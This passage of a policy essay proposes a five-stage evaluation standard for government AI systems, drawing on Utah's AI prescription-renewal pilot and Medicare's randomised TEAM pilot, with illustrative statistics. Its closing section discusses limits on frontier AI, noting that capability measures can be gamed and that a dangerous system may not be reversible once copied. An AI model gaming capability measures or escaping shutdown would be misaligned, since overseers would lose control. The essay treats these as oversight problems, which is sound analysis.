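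This reasoning assumes that someone will keep collecting evidence after the expansion and that officials will act on it. Robodebt continued for more than two years after tribunal members began rejecting its debts. A national rollout can also remove the comparison group, as it nearly did for hospital bonuses, and researchers may then never get better evidence.

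## What would a credible standard for high-stakes AI require?

An agency that wants good evidence after a national rollout has to plan for it before the first pilot begins. A credible standard would take a high-stakes AI system through five stages, and the agency would fix the rules for passing and stopping each one in advance. The rules that now govern Medicare's pilots, US agencies' use of AI and high-risk AI in the EU don't require this sequence, but most of its parts already exist:

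| Stage | Question | Existing practice | What would be new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Does the AI judge cases as well as people do? | Massachusetts hospitals tested a sepsis alarm this way | Agencies would have to do it before live use |
| Live use with every case reviewed | What happens when people work with the AI? | Utah's prescription pilot; the DECIDE-AI guideline | A pass mark based on how often people disagree with each other |
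| Mandatory trial in random areas | Does AI do better than the same rule without AI? | Medicare's TEAM pilot chose areas by lottery | Areas with the new rule but no AI |
| Expansion in random order | Does the effect last as the program grows? | Medicare extended ambulance approval in five groups | A lottery for the order, and an evaluation at each step |
| National use with a holdout | Does the system still work years later? | None of the national programs described earlier planned one | The whole stage |

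Suppose a health agency wants AI to help review requests for several procedures that doctors can now order without approval. The thresholds below are invented for this example.

### Silent running

Silent running on real requests lets the agency find common mistakes before anyone acts on the AI's answers. In the example, nobody reviews these requests yet, so the agency would have nothing to compare the AI's answers with unless it also paid clinicians to judge the requests.

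An expert panel settles the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the AI. Suppose the AI and the clinicians both judge 4,000 requests. In 140 cases only the AI is right, and in 120 only the clinicians are. The AI therefore makes 0.5 fewer mistakes per 100 requests, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 fewer to 0.3 more. If the agency had decided to accept at most one extra mistake per 100, the AI would pass.

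The AI would also have to pass for each important group. If 200 of the requests came from patients under 65 with disabilities, the interval around the same advantage of 0.5 would run from 4 fewer to 3 more. The agency would need to test the AI on more of these patients' requests before using it for this group.

The agency should stop this stage and send the system back to the vendor if the AI denies urgent requests that the panel considers clearly valid, or can't read the records that many clinics send. The agency should choose the requests and pay the experts itself, so that the vendor doesn't evaluate its own system. Before live use begins, the agency should publish the error rate for each group and the number of requests used to calculate it.

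### Live use with every case reviewed

The next stage tests how reviewers respond to the AI by showing them its answers, but a clinician still makes every decision. The DECIDE-AI guideline covers early live tests of this kind. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* explains that Vasey and colleagues developed it by consensus with 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups. The guideline focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, how people work with the system, and preparation for larger trials. Its checklist, reprinted in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, has 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones. For example, researchers must describe current practice and say who will use the system and where it fits into patients' care.

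DECIDE-AI sets standards for reporting, so researchers could follow it while describing a dangerous system. An agency has to set its own criteria for passing a system. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* describes two related guidelines that would suit the later randomised trial, SPIRIT-AI for the plan and CONSORT-AI for the results.

Utah has gone further by tying doctors' oversight to the number of cases they have reviewed. Since January 2026, people there have been able to renew prescriptions through Doctronic, an AI service, for $4. It covers about 190 medicines, including drugs for blood pressure and diabetes. It can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled drugs. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the planned phases, and Fortune (2026) adds the 10% check at the end:

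| Requests in each group of medicines | When a physician reviews them |
|---|---|
| First 250 | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 | Afterwards |
| All later ones | A 10% sample, plus cases that the AI refers to a clinician |

Accounts of the first threshold differ. Healthesystems describes it as 250 patients in total, while Deseret News (2026) reported in April that the system needed 250 renewals in each of nine drug classes and hadn't reached that yet. When the state's medical licensing board objected to the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined to suspend it and replied that the company must show consistent safety in the first phase before moving to the second.

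In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. By the end of September, the AI had completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests the service had received. The company reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. But the state's reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns, and in each case both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. That is about 2% of renewals if the reviewers checked 600, and a higher share if they checked fewer.

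Utah's experience suggests several improvements. By the rule of three, even 250 renewals with no unsafe ones would be compatible with an unsafe renewal rate of 1.2%. A 91% agreement rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often physicians agree with each other. If two physicians working separately agree on 92% of requests, the AI is doing about as well as a colleague would, but if they agree on 99%, it is doing much worse. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to publish the AI's disagreement rate alongside the rate between humans. Companies should also publish the date of each move to a new phase and the results that triggered it.

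A physician's agreement with the AI is weaker evidence if the physician sees only what the AI collected, as seems to have happened in Utah. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in public documents to show that the AI could see laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some of the medicines are unsafe without regular blood tests. If the AI fails to ask about a kidney problem, a physician who reads only its summary may miss it too. In May, the state considered requiring access to patients' existing records (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). An agency could at least give reviewers the full records for a random sample of cases.

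A credible standard should also require evaluators to look for harm instead of waiting for reports. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware". But a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell the company that renewed the prescription. Evaluators could find such patients by linking renewals to hospital records.

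In the example, the agency could require 5,000 reviewed requests. To pass, the AI could disagree with clinicians at most one percentage point more often than clinicians disagree with each other, and reviewers would have to catch at least 80% of its wrong recommendations. The agency could measure how many they catch by planting known mistakes among the real recommendations and having a second clinician check each decision before it took effect. It would pause the system after any death or serious injury that might be due to the AI, and end the test if an independent panel confirmed that the AI was the cause and the vendor couldn't fix the problem.

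Paid clinicians with no ties to the vendor should do the evaluation. Utah relied first on the company's own physicians and then on 10 volunteers. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that in October the state announced more clinical pilots, including ones for acne care and postpartum physical therapy, this time with outside evaluators.

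Utah postponed most measurements of benefit until later phases. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Checking safety first makes sense, but finding out whether patients take their medicines more regularly will require a comparison group. The next stage also has to include places that didn't volunteer, to avoid selection bias.

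### A mandatory trial with areas that have no AI

Medicare's TEAM pilot shows that a government can make participation compulsory and choose the places by lottery. The pilot began in January 2026 and will last five years. According to CMS's *Transforming Episode Accountability Model*, hospitals are responsible for the cost and quality of five kinds of operation, including joint replacement, heart bypass and spinal fusion, and of the care that follows.

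Under the rules in eCFR's *Transforming Episode Accountability Model (TEAM)* (2024), CMS rated urban areas and their surrounding counties "high" or "low" on four measures: average spending, number of hospitals, experience with earlier bundled payment pilots, and number of safety-net hospitals, which serve many poor patients. These ratings sorted the areas into 16 groups. CMS then created a 17th group for areas with a very high number of safety-net hospitals, and an 18th mainly for areas that still had hospitals in earlier pilots. It drew areas at random from every group, with probabilities between 20% and 50%. Milliman reports that CMS selected 188 of 803 areas.

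Because some areas were more likely to be picked, evaluators have to weight the results. Suppose all areas have the same number of patients, and the pilot saves $100 per patient in 20 areas that each had a 50% chance of selection and $20 per patient in 40 areas that each had a 20% chance. The simple average is about $47. But the first group represents 40 areas and the second represents 200, so the average for all 240 areas is about $33.

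TEAM also let hospitals from two earlier pilots volunteer if they were outside the selected areas. Evaluators should analyse each area as the lottery assigned it, or leave these hospitals' areas out of the comparison. Moving the volunteers into the pilot group would bring back the self-selection that the lottery was meant to remove.

For an AI system, the lottery should create three groups of areas:

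| Group | Do doctors need approval? | Who reviews requests? |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No | Nobody |
| Human review | Yes | Clinicians |
| AI-assisted review | Yes | Clinicians using the AI system |

Comparing these groups would separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the AI, which WISeR can't do. This works only if the agency pays reviewers the same way in both groups that require approval. If it plans to pay AI vendors a share of the savings, as in WISeR, it needs a fourth group to test the effect of that payment.

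Six states would be far too few. Suppose the use of these procedures normally changes by different amounts in different places, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. With n areas per group, the smallest difference the trial is likely to detect is about

2.8 × 12 × √(2/n).

That is about 6 points with 60 areas per group, but 34 points with two states per group, more than twice the total drop that researchers found in WISeR.

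The pass rule should set a limit on how much serious harm may rise, as Sweden's breast-screening trial did for interval cancers. Suppose 2% of patients normally need emergency care within 90 days, and the agency decides that it will accept an increase of less than 0.2 percentage points. The AI-assisted areas might differ from the human-review areas in these ways:

| Difference in emergency care (95% confidence interval) | Decision |
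|---|---|
| −0.10 to +0.15 points | Pass, because any increase is below the limit |
| +0.05 to +0.60 points | Stop, because harm has increased |
| −0.20 to +0.50 points | Continue the trial, because the result is unclear |

Compared with human review, the system should also have to improve something the agency named in advance, such as net cost or waiting times.

The eCFR's *Termination of TEAM or TEAM participant from model by CMS* lists reasons CMS may end the TEAM pilot but states that CMS's reasons are "not limited to" those. An agency needs some freedom to respond to surprises, but it could also use that freedom to drop a trial whose results embarrass it. A credible standard would require officials to explain publicly any decision to end a trial for a reason the rules don't list.

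The agency should hire independent evaluators before the lottery and give them direct access to medical claims. The evaluators should publish their plan and main measures before anyone knows which areas will get the AI, and publish the results by a fixed date, however they turn out.

### Expansion in random order

If the system passes, some of the remaining areas will have to get it before others. The agency could divide them into five groups by lottery and add one group every six months. The last group would join two years after the first, and until then evaluators could use the areas still waiting as a comparison group. If the agency started with its best-prepared areas instead, the waiting areas would no longer be a fair comparison.

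Evaluators must not use areas that already have the system as an unaffected comparison group. Suppose AI cuts an area's waiting times by 10 days in the first six months and by a total of 16 days after a year. In a new group's first six months, its waits fall by 10 days, while waits in the group that joined six months earlier fall by a further six. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of four days, although the true effect in the new group is 10. Comparing the new group with areas that don't yet have the system avoids this error.

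The expansion should mainly test whether the program changes as it grows. Before each step, the evaluators should publish a forecast of savings, appeals and harm for the next group, based on the results so far. The agency should add another group only if the results fall within the forecast range, and should pause if appeals take longer than 30 days or reviewers have less than 10 minutes per case. If harm exceeds the limit from the trial, the agency should stop the expansion and switch the AI off. The lottery order and the results should also be public.

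This stage has limits. Doctors in areas that have yet to join may change their behaviour because they know the system is coming, and many will hear about it from colleagues. The comparison group also disappears once the last areas join, so measuring slow effects requires some areas to stay out.

### National use with a holdout

In a holdout, a small, randomly chosen share of areas continues without the AI after the rest of the country adopts it. If the approval rule has proved useful, human reviewers in these areas can keep applying it. Patients there still get a decision on the same criteria, and some clinicians stay in practice at reviewing cases without AI. The agency can call on these clinicians if the software fails.

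The holdout doesn't have to be large. With 803 areas and the same 12-point variation as before, the smallest difference it could reliably detect is:

| Areas in the holdout | Share of all areas | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2% | 8.5 points |
| 40 | 5% | 5.5 points |
| 80 | 10% | 4.0 points |
| 400 | 50% | 2.4 points |

Leaving 10% of the country out of the deployment instead of 5% helps, but leaving out half would add little relative to the number of people affected. At least some of the areas left out should never have had the AI, because reviewers who have used it may lose skill.

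A national auditor, independent of the agency that bought the system, should estimate the system's effect every year and publish the estimate. The system passes for another year if it still meets the limits from the trial. If harm exceeds those limits, the agency returns to human review within a time limit it has already tested in a drill. Every few years, officials should decide publicly whether the holdout is still worth keeping.

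### When a change sends the system back

A change to the system should return it only to the earliest stage whose answer the change could alter:

| Change | Return to |
|---|---|
| The vendor retrains the software | Silent running |
| The AI starts to cite sources, or reviewers get less time per case | Live use with every case reviewed |
| Clinicians stop reviewing denials, or vendors start earning money from them | Mandatory trial |
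| Coverage grows much faster than planned | The previous step of the expansion |
| The agency wants to close the holdout areas | Annual review, with the auditor's advice |

If the new version passes, it can start at the stage the old one had reached. Most updates would then take weeks. Small fixes could go ahead under a change control plan like those the FDA authorises for medical devices. An extension to new patients or procedures should start with silent running, and also get its own trial if the harm could be slow or hard to notice.

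### What is it worth to wait?

Suppose officials have three years in which to use a system. They think there is a 70% chance that it helps, with a gain of $400 million a year nationwide, and a 30% chance that it harms, with a loss of $900 million a year. If they expand it and can't reverse the decision, the expected result is

3 × (0.7 × 400 − 0.3 × 900) = $30 million.

If they test it for a year first and the test reveals the truth, they will use it for the remaining two years only if it helps:

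2 × 0.7 × 400 = $560 million.

They could also expand now, find out the truth during the first year, and switch the system off if it is harmful. The first year yields an expected $10 million, and the next two are the same as after a test:

10 + 560 = $570 million.

This is the best result, but only if officials can learn how well the system works after it has gone national. Without a holdout, they may have no good comparison and leave the system running, which brings the expected gain back down to $30 million. The holdout is therefore worth $540 million in this example.

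The $10 million advantage of expanding first over testing first is also fragile. Each extra year needed to shut down a harmful system costs an expected 0.3 × 900 = $270 million, so a two-week delay eliminates the advantage. So does lowering the chance that the system helps from 70% to 69%. Expanding first also carries a 30% risk of doing $900 million of harm to people in the first year, which a later shutdown can't undo. If the loss includes deaths or lost homes, officials have good reason to test first even when the expected values are close.

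A real test sometimes gives the wrong answer. If it is right 90% of the time, whether the system helps or harms, testing first yields

2 × (0.7 × 0.9 × 400 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 900) = $450 million.

That is still far better than expanding irreversibly. Testing is worthwhile unless officials are already confident that the system helps. With a perfect test, irreversible expansion is better once the chance that the system helps exceeds about 87%.

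A trial covering a fifth of the country would expose a fifth as many people to harm and reduce the loss in the bad case from $900 million to $180 million, while still providing the evidence for the next two years.

### Objections to the standard

In the example, silent running and live review might take six months each, and the trial and expansion two years each, so the system would take five years to reach the whole country. If it works, people in the last areas will have gone without its benefits in the meantime. Agencies can reduce the delay by running the AI silently while they prepare the trial, and by starting to expand before the last results arrive if the early results predict them well. They should skip stages for systems that can do little harm, such as software that drafts internal emails.

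Cost is a weaker objection, at least in Medicare. Reviewing 5,000 requests twice, at 12 minutes per review and $150 an hour, would cost about $300,000. The mandatory trial would cost much more, but GAO found that the Innovation Center still had $8.0 billion uncommitted at the end of fiscal year 2024. A city like Amsterdam has no such budget, but smaller governments could run one trial together, as long as each then tested the system on its own cases.

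Leaving people out is unfair if officials already know that the system helps them. A lottery is easier to defend while the benefit is uncertain, because the people with the AI may end up worse off. Once the benefit is clear, a holdout has a cost. If the system gains $400 million a year, a 5% holdout gives up $20 million a year. Suppose the holdout would reveal a harmful change two years sooner than officials would otherwise notice it, preventing $1.8 billion of harm. It would then be worth keeping if the chance of such a change is more than about 1% a year. If the benefit is survival, though, officials should end the holdout as soon as there is strong evidence that the system saves lives.

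Software may also be out of date by the time a trial ends, so the agency can test a policy for updating the AI instead of a single version. Areas in the AI group would get every update that passes the earlier stages, while the other groups stay as they are. The trial would then measure what the agency will buy, a system that keeps changing under that policy. The trial could still miss a bad version that was in use for only a few weeks.

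Politics is probably the hardest problem. When TEAM was proposed, the surgeons' association, AAOS, wrote in its *TEAM Model Proposed Rule Summary* that it "strongly opposes any mandatory model". The compulsory joint replacement pilot lost half its areas after less than two years. But TEAM did begin, and CMS had already required kidney care providers in a random 30% of regions, plus Maryland, to join a pilot, according to eCFR's *Participant selection and geographic areas*. The lottery and compulsory participation are therefore feasible in Medicare. It is less certain that officials would pay for human reviewers in some areas when a vendor is offering to replace them, or keep a holdout after declaring success.

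A law or contract could make payment for the next stage depend on evidence from the previous one. If politicians reject most of the standard, they should at least keep the random order of expansion, because every rollout needs some order and drawing lots costs almost nothing.

### Strict trials or rapid testing?

Software companies often try many small changes on some of their users, keep the ones that work and move on within days. A government that did the same with AI would fix faults much sooner than if it froze the system for two years. Medical researchers also use adaptive trials, in which they check results along the way and may drop a treatment or assign more people to the one doing better.

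Rapid testing works well when results arrive quickly and mistakes are easy to correct. An agency could compare two versions of a letter in a week by counting how many recipients return the right documents. Rapid testing is poorly suited to harm that takes a year to appear. If an adaptive program assigns more patients to whichever system saves the most money this month, it may assign them to the one that wrongly denies the most treatment.

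Frequent checks also make false successes more likely. If a system has no effect and evaluators test for one at the usual 5% level at five evenly spaced points, they have about a 14% chance of finding a significant result at least once. They can bring this back to 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each test, roughly the 1.6% level, but they have to set that threshold before they start.

The two approaches can work together. Vendors could make rapid changes during silent running, when nobody acts on the answers, and improve letters or screens during live use. The mandatory trial would keep its areas, main measures and stopping rules fixed, even as the AI group received approved updates. Evaluators could check for serious harm every three months and stop early if they found it. They should be slower to stop for good results, because that would end the search for harms that take longer to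 appear.

### Limits on the most capable AI

In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, which reflects how well an AI system predicts text. In December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes AI capable and is easy to game.

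Companies could carry over part of the staged standard by fixing the rules for each limit in advance, letting outsiders check the evidence, and repeating the tests after major changes. Kaplan's objection also resembles the problem with England's hospital bonuses, where scores kept rising after the apparent benefit to patients had disappeared. Even a perfect measure of ability would only show when a company needs to prove its safeguards, and the company would still have to test separately whether they work.

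The randomised stages mostly wouldn't work for high-stakes AI. An agency can leave 40 areas without AI claim review, but no region can serve as a holdout from an AI system that might attack computer networks anywhere. A company also can't count on reversing its decision if someone has already copied the system or it has caused a disaster. In the three-year example, expanding first did slightly better only because officials could switch the system off. Without that option, the case for testing before each new limit is much stronger, though the tests would have to rely on simulations and closely contained use.
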